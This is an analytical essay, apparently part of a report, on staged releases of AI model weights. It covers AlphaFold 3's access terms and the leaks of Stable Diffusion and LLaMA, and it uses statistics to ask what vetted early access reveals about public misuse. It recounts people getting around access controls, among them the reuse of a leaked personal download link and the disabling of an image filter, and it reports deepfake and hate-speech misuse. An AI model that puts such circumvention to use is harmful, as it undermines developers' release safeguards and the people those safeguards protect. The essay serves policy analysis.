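DeepMind's terms of access to AlphaFold 3 look much more like protection for a business than a safety study. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, told *Nature* that it had to balance access for scientists against its parent company's plans for commercial drug discovery, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* recounts. ASBMB's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* observed that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason for limiting access. DeepMind had considered the subject, though, since it had consulted 50 experts about the capabilities and possible risks of AlphaFold models.

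Applicants for the AlphaFold 3 weights must belong to a non-commercial organisation, such as a university, research institute, government body or news organisation. Google DeepMind's request form requires a name, an organisational email address, a Google account and a link that confirms the organisation exists. On the next page, according to Boston University's guide for its researchers, applicants state whether they will share the weights with colleagues. Neither page requires publications or a research plan. DeepMind can refuse anyone and aims to answer within two to three working days. Boston University tells its researchers to expect a reply within a few hours to a few days.

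DeepMind's checks are lighter than Meta's. Meta's staff had at least a description of the project to read, while DeepMind mostly learns where an applicant works. A university scientist with a harmful but non-commercial purpose would have little trouble passing.

AlphaFold 3's terms forbid commercial use, including research on behalf of a company. Recipients may share the weights only within their own organisation and may not use the model's predictions to train a similar model. The training rule is meant to stop rivals from building a replacement and, like the commercial ban, does more to protect Isomorphic Labs than to stop someone from designing a toxin.

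DeepMind puts more effort into tracing copies. Every file of weights contains an identifier linked to the recipient's request, and Google records the download so that it can investigate violations. If someone posts a file online without removing the identifier, Google can find out whose copy it was. The University of Hong Kong's guidance, *AlphaFold 3*, tells each user to request a separate copy, which should make tracing more precise than if a whole department shared one file.

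Google DeepMind has only limited ways of learning what recipients do with the model. Its introduction to the code, *AlphaFold 3*, invites them to report software problems and to email stories of how the model helped their research. It also tells them to cite the AlphaFold 3 paper in any publication that uses the model, so DeepMind can follow published work through citations. Citations won't reveal a dangerous use that someone discovers but doesn't publish. People asked for success stories are also unlikely to email about failed experiments.

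The restrictions on AlphaFold 3's weights were still in place in mid-2026, more than a year and a half after their release. Under DeepMind's June instructions, people still had to request the weights, and DeepMind decided whether to grant them. The University of Hong Kong was telling its users the same in August. The rules for the code seem to have loosened. The request form described a non-commercial licence in April, but the June page listed the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A company can therefore use the code, but it would have to train its own weights because it can't use DeepMind's.

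Other groups have built open alternatives to AlphaFold 3. In *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*, Buntz (2026) names Boltz, Chai, OpenFold and Protenix as model families that followed AlphaFold. OpenFold3, which predicts how proteins interact with drugs, antibodies and genetic material, came out in October 2025, according to *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026). It arrived eleven months after academics could first request AlphaFold 3's weights, and may not have been the first open alternative. In May 2026, Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, another open model for predicting such interactions, and claimed state-of-the-art accuracy for it.

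DeepMind's restrictions helped one of these rivals, OpenFold, get funding. It needed millions of dollars' worth of computing power, and drug companies paid for it because they did not want to depend on Google. Restricted access had also prompted researchers to replicate GPT-2, but the drug companies had far more money than those researchers and an obvious commercial reason to spend it.

OpenFold also stages its releases by audience, but its first users are the drug companies that fund it. Understanding AI reports that these companies can use the models internally before OpenFold releases them to the public with the training data and source code. The companies can also influence the project's research priorities in return for their support. They have good reason to report errors that would spoil a drug programme, but nobody is paying them to look for ways to misuse the model.

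## How did leaks end the research stage of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA?

OPT-175B apparently stayed with the people Meta had approved. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, and LLaMA, the family of language models Meta built after OPT, both leaked. Copies of their weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, each about a week after approved researchers could first get them.

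### Stable Diffusion in August 2022

Stability AI, a London start-up, produced Stable Diffusion with the company Runway and a research group at LMU Munich. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* opened what the company called the first stage of the release, in which researchers could apply for the weights and, once approved, download them from Hugging Face. The company said a public release would follow soon. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, dates the announcement to 10 August 2022 and puts the number of researchers at about 1,000. The online folder holding the researchers' version, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v-1-3-original* (2022), dates from the same day.

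The researchers' licence, a few sentences long, let them use the weights only for research and pass them on only with the authors' explicit consent. Rombach and Esser's *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (2022) replaced it with a licence dated 22 August that allows sharing and commercial use, so the restriction on sharing was meant to last less than two weeks.

This does not match Solaiman's account of a hosted first stage and a leak 12 days later. Both descriptions are partly right, because two kinds of access ran side by side. More than 10,000 testers had been using the model through a server on the chat service Discord, where they typed a description and got a picture back. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) described even the researchers' access as going through Discord, which may be why the first stage came to look purely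 hosted. But the Discord testers never had the files, so the copies on 4chan probably came from an approved researcher or someone else with access to the weights.

The 12-day figure is also doubtful. Twelve days after 10 August is 22 August, when Stability AI itself released the model publicly. AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August, though it relies on a single news report. Solaiman may have counted from an earlier point in the Discord test, or mistaken the public release for the leak. Most likely, researchers had the weights for about a week before copies spread on 4chan, and the public release followed about five days later.

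Users of 4chan made pornographic images of celebrities with the leaked model, according to the database and ActuIA. Stable Diffusion had no filter against pictures of public figures, unlike DALL-E 2, OpenAI's hosted image generator. It also needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a good gaming computer could produce a picture in seconds. A leaked copy of OPT-175B would have been useless to almost everyone on 4chan, because Meta's code ran it on 16 data-centre processors. By about 24 August, Reddit had banned several forums that distributed pornographic images made with Stable Diffusion, according to the OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022).

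### The public release five days later

PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) reports that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, announced the public release on 22 August. Four days earlier, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) still gave the timing as "in the coming weeks". The leak may have hurried the company, but it already favoured openness and had promised from the start that a public release would come soon. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* refers to weeks of work on a safe and ethical release and doesn't mention the leak.

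The public received almost the same model as the researchers. The researchers had version 1.3, which Stability AI labelled 440k, and the public got version 1.4, labelled 470k, with what the company called a few extra training steps. If the labels count steps in thousands, the difference is 30,000 steps. By comparison, version 1.3 had taken 195,000 steps beyond version 1.2, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*. Anything the researchers learned about version 1.3 should therefore hold for version 1.4, which is the main advantage of releasing weights to researchers first.

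The software around the model changed more. Stability AI added a classifier that checks finished pictures and removes unwanted ones. It is on by default, but users can adjust it or, as ActuIA noted, switch it off. People who already had the leaked weights did not need to install it.

It is hard to tell what Stability AI learned from the research stage. The company wrote that the output of its Discord testers, who were making 1.7 million images a day, had given it "numerous insights", but did not say what they were. It also said it had used data from these tests to prepare the release. The clearest public sign of what people would do with the model came from pictures on 4chan, made by people who had not agreed to test it. If Stability AI saw those pictures before 22 August, they did not change its plan, except perhaps for the classifier.

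### LLaMA's first week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. As with OPT-175B, it considered applications case by case and allowed only non-commercial research, but this time the restriction covered every size. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. The Times did not say how many of the 4,000 already had the files when they leaked. Still, the scale differed from that of OPT-175B, for which Meta had approved 668 entities in twelve weeks.

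The newspaper's sources said some of Meta's legal and policy staff had resisted the release, partly because Meta would take the blame if people misused the model. They lost the argument at a time when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to catch up with ChatGPT.

LLaMA was also more tempting to leak than OPT-175B. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on many standard benchmarks, and a hobbyist with a copy could run it on a single data-centre processor rented for a few dollars an hour.

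On Friday 3 March, a 4chan user posted a torrent of LLaMA, a small file that lets people download a larger set of files from one another. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that links quickly spread across the internet. Someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page for the LLaMA code. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who could compare the leaked files with the official ones, told The Verge that they matched (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

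Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts online as shawwn (2023), wrote that he had started downloading the torrent but was too impatient to wait for it to finish. He looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link. Meta had sent this personal link to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. Presser used it to download the models directly from Meta's servers and told everyone else how to do the same.

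Meta shut the link off about two hours later, at around two in the morning. Presser then set to work and within 90 minutes had put a full copy on a storage service that charges nothing for downloads. His notes in *llama-dl* (shawwn) date this to the first weekend after the leak. He assumed that thousands of people had used his copy. The torrent would have kept working without him, so Meta gained very little by closing its link and probably could not have gained much more by closing it an hour earlier.

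The leaker's name never seems to have become public. Presser doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee, because the link in the torrent looked like those Meta sent to approved applicants. He thought Meta could trace the link to its recipient by checking its records. That is plausible, but it would work only if the leaker had carelessly left their own link in the torrent. Meta refused to discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge.

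### How Meta and the US Senate responded

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) also reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

At the same time, Meta tried to remove copies. It asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to take down one user's copy, which it described as unauthorised distribution and copyright infringement. The copy went offline. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned its users against uploading the weights. These measures made LLaMA harder to find on mainstream sites but did not affect the torrent.

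Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, given how few protections it had. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and whether it had assessed the risk of the weights reaching anyone else. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an interface or in a restricted environment on its own computers.

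These were good questions about a research stage, and the original announcement could easily have answered the first. The letter is less convincing on harm. It notes that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But its main example of actual use after three months was people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder. The senators rightly found it "easy to imagine" that spammers would adopt the model, but they had no case to cite.

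Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. The experts VentureBeat interviewed saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

### What people built with LLaMA

Early users thought LLaMA was poor. Presser was also unimpressed at first, but he came to blame Meta's code for generating text. He thought its default temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely words, was too high. The code also lacked a repetition penalty, which makes the program less likely to reuse words it has just written, so the model kept repeating the same point. After he changed these settings, he judged LLaMA close to GPT-3. His test was not rigorous, since it consisted largely of questions about *Star Trek*, but other users reported similar improvements.

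A developer could easily make the same mistake in a research stage. If recipients run a model with bad settings and report that it writes rubbish, the developer may conclude that it is too weak to be dangerous. Someone outside the approved group may then correct the settings in an afternoon.

People also reduced the hardware requirements faster than some experts expected. Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA well. The largest version needs about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, too much for a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. By 5 March, a user had fit it on one such processor, which rented for $1.50 an hour, by storing each parameter in one byte. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the programmer Simon Willison got the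 13-billion-parameter version running on a laptop.

Modified models also appeared within weeks. Researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, creating Alpaca. They put up a public demonstration but soon took it down, and the senators mention incorrect information and troubling answers in their letter. The researchers also withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

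Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, turned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA into a chatbot on Discord, where users got it to produce hate speech. He said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately. If so, this misuse did not require a leak, since an approved recipient could let strangers use the model without sharing its weights. Meta's vetting was meant to find researchers, and Meta doesn't seem to have asked who else they might give access to.

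### Later leaks

Sometimes the party accused of leaking a model is one of its developers. In the autumn of 2022, Runway, which had helped build Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI called this a leak and asked the site to take the model down, then withdrew the request, as the discussion thread *Legal issue(s)* shows. Runway evidently thought it was entitled to publish the model. Partners who jointly develop a model need to agree on who can end the research stage, because otherwise any one of them may do it.

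Another Stability AI research version leaked in the summer of 2023. The company had given SDXL 0.9, a preview of its next image generator, to researchers who applied, and copies spread before the finished version came out in July. In January 2024, an unknown user posted a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. Llama 3.1 405B leaked in July 2024, about a day before Meta officially released it.

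These leaks did very different amounts of damage. Meta had already decided to publish Llama 3.1 405B, so it lost no evidence and hardly any control when the model leaked a day early. SDXL 0.9 leaked while testing was still under way. Mistral had shared its model with customers for business reasons, and the leak made the weights public although the company had not decided to release them openly.

### What a leak does to the evidence

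Some evidence remains valid after a leak, such as university researchers' measurements of how persuasive a model's propaganda is. The developer can also still ask approved recipients what they found. LLaMA's leak did not prevent anyone from studying its biases.

A leak spoils the attempt to learn from how people use the model. During the research stage, the developer knows who the users are. If a harmful picture appears, somebody on a list of a thousand names probably made it or helped someone else make it. After the leak, anyone could have made it. Good behaviour by the thousand also becomes less relevant, because the developer now needs to know how a much larger group that never applied for access behaves.

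The developer cannot count or question the people who use leaked copies. Stability AI knew how many images its Discord testers made each day, but for the leaked copies it had to rely on public posts, as OpenAI had with GPT-2. Takedown notices may make this worse by driving users from public sites to places the developer can't see. A developer should therefore plan how it would keep learning about the model's use after a leak.

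A leak can also reveal things that approved researchers would not. After Stable Diffusion leaked, 4chan users, the people a misuse study most needs to cover, briefly tried it, with unpleasant results. After LLaMA leaked, people found better settings and cheaper ways to run it. But nobody chose a sample or recorded the failures, and a leak is in effect an early public release, so it can't be stopped if the results are bad.

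After the leak, the research licence still restricted the people who respected it. *Runaway LLaMA* called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's rules, and gave Alpaca as the example. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking for it. A researcher who wanted to build a detector for LLaMA's text, but whom Meta had turned down, could break the rules or wait, while a spammer could simply use the leaked copy.

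This imbalance gives a developer a reason to publish the model officially after a leak. Most of the people who gain access at that point were unwilling to use a stolen copy, so the official release adds less risk than it would have before the leak. It still adds some, because it comes with working instructions and appears on popular websites, and some people who would misuse a model are too lazy or unskilled to find a torrent. In March 2023, The Verge still wrote that LLaMA would do very little for the average internet user.

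A leak does even more to weaken a decision not to publish. Suppose Stability AI had learned on 20 August that the model was far more harmful than it had thought. It could have cancelled the public release, refused to host the weights and asked others not to share them. These steps would have reduced the harm somewhat, but 4chan users would have kept their copies. The research stage was supposed to produce findings before the weights were irreversibly released, but the leak had already released them.

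If developers routinely respond to a leak by opening the model, an approved recipient who favours open access can get it by leaking the model, but if they never do, honest researchers are left worse off than everyone else. I don't see a rule that avoids both problems, although a developer could reduce the temptation to leak by announcing from the start when the public stage will begin. Stability AI's model leaked even though the company had promised a public release soon.

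### The case for early access

Many people were glad that LLaMA leaked. Di Ferrante thought open models would prevent OpenAI and a few others from monopolizing such systems. Presser wanted a model on his own computer that could read his email and book his doctor's appointments. He expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one, mostly because misusing a language model takes talent and patience that criminals tend to lack. He pointed out that people had made similar warnings about the full GPT-2, and that four years later hardly anyone cared about it.

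Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Verge, made a more careful version of this argument. They noted that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, yet there seemed to be no documented cases. They excluded students' cheating and websites full of machine-written filler, since the people responsible did not mean to cause harm. Others expected the wave to arrive now, including Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, who told his followers to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts".

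The absence of documented misuse is some evidence, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2, because competent fraudsters do not document their tools. The absence is also limited to text models. Stable Diffusion, an image model, had documented victims within days, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) described a supply of image models adapted to make deepfakes, 96% of which targeted women.

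Jack Clark, who had defended GPT-2's staged release at OpenAI and had since co-founded Anthropic, worried instead about undiscovered abilities. He wrote in his newsletter that nobody knew everything these models could do, so every widely distributed model was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability. Harmless experience with LLaMA doesn't really answer this worry, because a later model might have an ability that LLaMA lacked.

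The benefits of openness are a weak argument for the Stable Diffusion leak. Willison (2022) stressed in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that Stability AI had released the whole model and allowed commercial use, and The Verge credited that openness with countless new applications. But almost all the people who built them could have started on 22 August anyway, when the model was publicly released. The leak let them start five days earlier, and it gave people on 4chan a model without even an optional filter.

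The argument is stronger for LLaMA, because Meta had announced no date for a public release. Without the leak, Presser and many other hobbyists might have waited indefinitely. Biderman, whose own group publishes open models, still regretted the leak. She thought ignoring the terms under which people share their work in good faith would damage trust between companies and researchers and make it harder for anyone to release their work.

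## What can each design tell a developer about a full public release?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would like to know how many people will use the model to cause harm. One measure is the number of harmful users per 100,000 people who get the full model. Nobody can observe that rate in advance, because the public doesn't have the full model yet. The design of a staged release determines what the developer can observe during it.

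| | The public | Vetted recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Staging by size: the developer observes this | Neither design requires this, but a developer can measure it |
| Full model | The developer wants to know this | Staging by audience: the developer observes this |

Staging by size therefore requires the developer to extrapolate across capability, and staging by audience requires it to extrapolate across people.

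### From a small model to a large one

GPT-2 shows that extrapolating from a less capable model to a more capable one can work for one property and fail for another. Solaiman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the 774-million-parameter model and the full model in their tests for gender, racial and religious bias. But the full model responded more readily to a language written in a non-Latin script.

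Releasing several sizes is more informative than releasing one because it shows how results change with size. OpenAI's simplest detector classified text from the smallest GPT-2 with 88% accuracy and text from the full model with 74%, where guessing would give 50%. A developer can plot such results for the sizes it has already released and estimate the result for the next size.

However, misuse may not rise smoothly with model size. In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues reported that it was still difficult to get GPT-2 to write convincing template messages consistently without a lot of human oversight. A spammer who has to check every message gains little from a model. Misuse could therefore stay close to zero through several sizes, then jump once the messages no longer need checking.

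### From vetted recipients to the public

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a treatment on one group of patients and doctors want to use it on another. Statisticians use the term transportability for the conditions under which a result from one population holds in another. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives formal rules for deciding whether a result carries over, but researchers must first judge how the populations differ.

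People inside and outside the study must respond alike once researchers have accounted for relevant traits such as age. Every relevant type of person in the target population must also have some chance of being in the study, a condition called positivity or, in *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025), overlap. A statistician can give elderly patients more weight if a trial has too few of them, but not if it has none.

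By vetting applicants, the developer deliberately violates positivity. The rate of misuse depends heavily on whether people want to misuse the model, and the developer screens applicants to keep out those who do. The better the screening works, the less the developer can learn about those people. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) explains that if all the criteria for entering a trial also matter for the transfer, the trial's results can be extended only to eligible people who did not take part. For OPT-175B, these would be researchers whom Meta would have approved but who never applied.

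In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a study excludes a whole group. They used a trial that compared two text messages, one offering a home test for sexually transmitted infections and the other a test at a walk-in clinic. They deleted the women from the data and tried to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Among the men, 53% of those offered the home test got tested within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered the walk-in test.

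Applying the men's results to the whole clinic overestimated the benefit of home tests, which had worked less well for women. The researchers could see the error only because they had kept the women's data. When they added accurate outside information about women, their estimate nearly matched the one from the complete trial, though it was less precise. Inaccurate information led them to overestimate the benefit again.

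A model developer would similarly need outside information about likely misusers, for example from cases in which fraudsters used existing models. As Zivich and colleagues point out, applying the study's result to everyone amounts to assuming that the excluded group does not differ at all from the group studied. Ignoring the excluded group is therefore not necessarily more cautious than guessing how it differs.

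Without outside information, a developer can only work out the lowest and highest possible misuse rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the public would fail the vetting and that nobody else would misuse the model. The rate could then be anywhere from zero, if none of that 1% misuse it, to 1,000 per 100,000 people, if all of them do. That range is too wide to help with a release decision.

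Being in the research stage may also change how people behave. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) notes that the standard methods assume it doesn't. That assumption is doubtful for someone who has given a university address, accepted a licence and downloaded a file that DeepMind can trace. The same person might be less careful with an anonymous download.

Recipients also chose to apply, so they probably know more about language models than the average person who would download one later. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn of a similar bias in drug studies, whose volunteers may be unusually health-conscious or unusually ill.

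These problems matter less for facts about the model itself. If the full model reproduces a private address from its training data, it can do so for anyone who enters the same prompt.

### Combining the observations

A developer can combine both kinds of evidence if it also measures what vetted people can do with the small model. Suppose that moving from the small model to the full one multiplies the rate of harmful use by the same factor in both groups. Then:

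full/public = small/public × (full/vetted ÷ small/vetted)

Here "small/public" means the rate for the public using the small model, and the other labels follow the same pattern. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson, 2022) derives the equivalent formula for medicine. It considers a population in which everyone still receives an old treatment, while a trial elsewhere has compared that treatment with a new one. The formula multiplies the population's existing rate by the ratio from the trial. The small model corresponds to the old treatment and the full model to the new one.

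Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer publishes the small model and finds 2 harmful users per 100,000. It asks vetted researchers to use both models for a harmful test task, such as writing a scam message that fools a panel of readers. The researchers succeed 5% of the time with the small model and 20% with the full one, which is four times as often. The developer therefore estimates that a full public release would lead to 2 × 4 = 8 harmful users per 100,000.

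The test task is a proxy for real incidents, which are too rare among vetted recipients to count. Even if recipients misused the models as often as the public in this example, 1,000 of them would produce an average of 0.02 incidents with the small model and 0.08 with the full one. The developer would very likely see none with either, so it couldn't calculate a ratio. Dahabreh and colleagues treat the need for a nonzero rate as a mild technical requirement, but in a research stage it rules out counting incidents, the most obvious way to measure the ratio.

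The proxy has to grow in proportion to the rate of misuse, though it doesn't have to equal it. OpenAI used GPT-2's credibility scores as a proxy to judge how much risk the full model would add. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the last increase in size improved the model's best texts more than its average ones. The average score would therefore understate the gain to a propagandist who publishes only the best drafts.

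Meta's release of OPT made this calculation possible in principle, since the public had the smaller models and approved researchers had every size.

The estimate of 8 per 100,000 is also imprecise. If the developer saw 2 harmful users among exactly 100,000 people, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per 100,000, or roughly 1 to 29 after multiplying by four. The factor of four is uncertain too. If researchers made 100 attempts with each model, the interval for that factor would run from about 1.6 to 10. The developer may also have missed harmful users of the small model. If it noticed only one in ten, the estimate for the full model rises to 80 per 100,000.

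Multiplying rather than adding is an assumption. Suppose a developer could measure misuse among vetted people directly and found rates of 1 per 100,000 with the small model and 4 with the full one. If the public's rate with the small model is 2, multiplying by the ratio gives a public rate of 8 with the full model, but adding the difference gives 5. Dahabreh and colleagues show that both assumptions can hold only if the new treatment has no average effect or the two populations have the same average outcomes under each treatment. They find no logical reason to prefer ratios in general, although epidemiologists tend to favour them, and recommend considering each case separately.

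### When the multiplication fails

Suppose 40 people in every 100,000 want to run a scam, and each makes one serious attempt. If 5% succeed, 2 of them become harmful users, and if 20% succeed, 8 do. The multiplication works here because the same number of people try in both cases and their chances improve by the same factor as the researchers'.

But a better model may attract more people. If 80 people per 100,000 try the full model, 16 succeed, twice the original estimate. Persistence can instead make the original estimate too high. A scammer who makes ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success with the small model and an 89% chance with the full one. The full model then multiplies misuse by only about 2.2, and the correct answer is between 4 and 5 per 100,000.

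The estimate also depends on users' skill. For example, the full model might raise the success rate from 10% to 20% for people who can program, and from 1% to 10% for people who can't. The estimate would then rise from 2 harmful users per 100,000 to 4 if all of those users are programmers, or to 20 if none are. Dahabreh and colleagues allow for such differences by calculating a separate ratio for each type of person and applying it to that type's existing rate. A developer that tests only computer scientists can't calculate the ratio for anyone else.

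The method fails completely if harm requires both a capable model and a motivated user. Suppose the small model cannot write working attack software, and no vetted recipient wants to attack anyone. The developer then sees no attacks by the public with the small model, and none by vetted recipients with either model. The public's attack rate with the full model could still be zero or 50 per 100,000, and the developer cannot tell which from these three zero rates.

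Hammad and colleagues describe a related problem in drug safety called effect modification, where a drug's effect depends on a patient trait such as sex. Averaging over all patients can hide a danger to one group. In a research stage, the developer may have excluded the group likely to misuse the model, so it can't find out how that group differs by analysing its data more carefully.

A test task partly solves this, because researchers can try to write attack software without wanting to use it. If they always fail with the small model and succeed 20% of the time with the full one, the developer can't calculate a ratio but does learn that the full model adds a new ability. It would then need to estimate how many people want that ability and could use it. Records of how people used the small model are a poor guide to that number, because people who wanted the ability had no reason to try a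 model that lacked it.

### When the developer sees no incidents

Often a developer's main result is that nobody reported any misuse. This is hard to interpret, as surgeons find with a series of operations without complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a formula that statisticians call the rule of three. If an event hasn't occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

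If each person has a probability p of causing an incident, the probability that none of n people does so is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is approximately 3/n, so with any higher p, the chance of seeing no incidents would be less than 5%.

If 1,000 recipients cause no incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a public of a million. This bound holds only if the recipients resembled the public and the developer saw every incident.

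If the developer notices only one incident in ten, the bound rises to 3%, or 30,000 people. The clean record limits only the chance that a recipient causes an incident the developer notices, and the chance of causing any incident is ten times as high.

In practice, the share of misuse that a developer notices depends on who is misusing the model. Solaiman and colleagues sorted GPT-2's potential misusers into three tiers: people with few skills and resources, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and advanced groups with a long-term agenda, including state-sponsored ones. OpenAI could learn little about the advanced groups from public forums, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. If a developer can't detect a group's activity at all, it can't conclude from a lack of reports that the group rarely misuses the model.

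*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Without similar details about GPT-SW3, nobody outside AI Sweden can use its six months without reported harm to calculate even a rough upper bound on the risk. Six months also reveal little about harm from tools that take a year to build.

Even a published number of recipients may not show how many people had access. Meta approved "entities", some of which may have had many users. Solaiman adds that a developer cannot fully monitor whether recipients share their access, for instance by sharing a screen or sending someone the weights.

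The figure of 3,000 people is an upper bound, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. A developer that entered 3,000 misusers into a cost-benefit calculation could reject a harmless model only because the test included too few people. The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what people already know about the risk and updates it with the new data.

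Even neutral starting assumptions about the misuse rate lead to different estimates. If the developer initially treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 1,000 recipients without an incident give an average estimate of about 0.1%. Another common neutral starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.05%. For a public of a million, the same record therefore implies about 1,000 misusers or about 500, depending on an assumption that isn't based on evidence about the model.

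The developer in the earlier example knows more than this. Suppose it wants to decide whether the full model's rate is 2 or 8 per 100,000. Even if recipients behaved like the public and the developer saw every incident, the chance of no incidents among 1,000 recipients would be 98% at the lower rate and 92% at the higher one. A research stage without incidents should therefore barely change its view of which rate is right. To bring the upper bound down to 8 per 100,000, it would need 37,500 recipients without an incident, more than nine times the 4,000 researchers to whom Meta reportedly released LLaMA.

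A small public model can reach far more people. If 100,000 people used it and the developer could be sure that none had misused it, the upper bound on the misuse rate would be 3 per 100,000. Multiplying by four gives a bound of 12 per 100,000 for the full model, much lower than the 300 per 100,000 from 1,000 recipients with no reported misuse. But a developer that publishes weights sees downloads rather than users, and it is less likely to notice misuse by strangers than by people whose names it knows.

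### How drug trials differ

Drug companies also test their products in stages before offering them to everyone. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), guidance from the US drug regulator, generally recommends testing drugs for long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions on 1,500 people. Of these, 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, if none of the 1,500 has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. If the side effect takes a year to appear and none of the 100 long-term users has it, its true rate could be as high as 3%.

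The FDA wants the people in late-stage trials to represent the patients who will eventually take the drug. It advises companies to exclude people only for a clear medical reason, and to include elderly people and patients with other illnesses where possible. A model developer does the opposite when it selects recipients who seem unlikely to misuse the weights, so it learns little about how people would misuse them after a full public release.

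Model size is a little like the dose of a drug. According to the FDA, data from doses above the one a company plans to sell are highly informative, because harmful effects may be easier to see at those doses. A developer who stages a release by size instead studies models smaller than the final one. The equivalent of a higher dose would be a stronger model than the planned release, or the same model fine-tuned for a harmful task. Testing the fine-tuned model is especially relevant because users of open weights can do that fine-tuning themselves.

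In a drug trial, a control group receives a placebo or another drug, which helps researchers estimate how often a problem occurs without the drug being tested. The FDA considers a control group necessary for detecting an increase in events that are already common among the patients. A very rare event, such as severe liver injury, can be a warning even without one. Phishing is common, so a developer would learn little about the risk the model adds from one phishing message sent by someone who received the weights. The developer would have to compare people who have the model with similar people who use existing tools. A single example of a new kind of attack would be more informative.

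The comparison with drug trials fails because people misuse models deliberately, whereas patients don't usually choose to have side effects. Patients also have a reason to tell their doctor about side effects, while people who misuse a model try to hide it and look for ways around safeguards. Their victims may not know that a model was involved. A side effect mainly harms the person who took the drug, but one person with a model may defraud thousands of others, so even a low rate of harmful users can mean a lot of harm.

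Drug trials take longer as well. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most advanced AI systems, notes that each phase of a drug trial needs approval and that review can take up to 30 days. Companies also use the results of one phase to design the next, so the trials last years, whereas training a frontier model typically takes months. A patent usually protects a drug company while it waits, but if a developer withheld a model for years, others would probably build an equivalent in that time.

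The FDA doesn't expect even rigorous trials to find every risk of a drug. Its guidance on monitoring drugs after approval, *Guidance for Industry*, calls collecting safety data at that stage critical, because many more people then take the drug, including people with other illnesses. If doctors discover a serious side effect, the regulator can add a warning or have the drug withdrawn, and patients can stop taking it. But a developer that discovers misuse after releasing a model's weights publicly cannot recall them.

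## What can vetted researchers' use reveal about public misuse?

Before releasing a model's weights to the public, a developer needs to know whether the model makes each misuse possible, how much skill and money the misuse takes, how often people will attempt it, and how much harm they will do. Vetted researchers can often answer the first two questions by trying the misuse themselves. They learn much less about frequency and harm, which depend on people who aren't part of the research stage.

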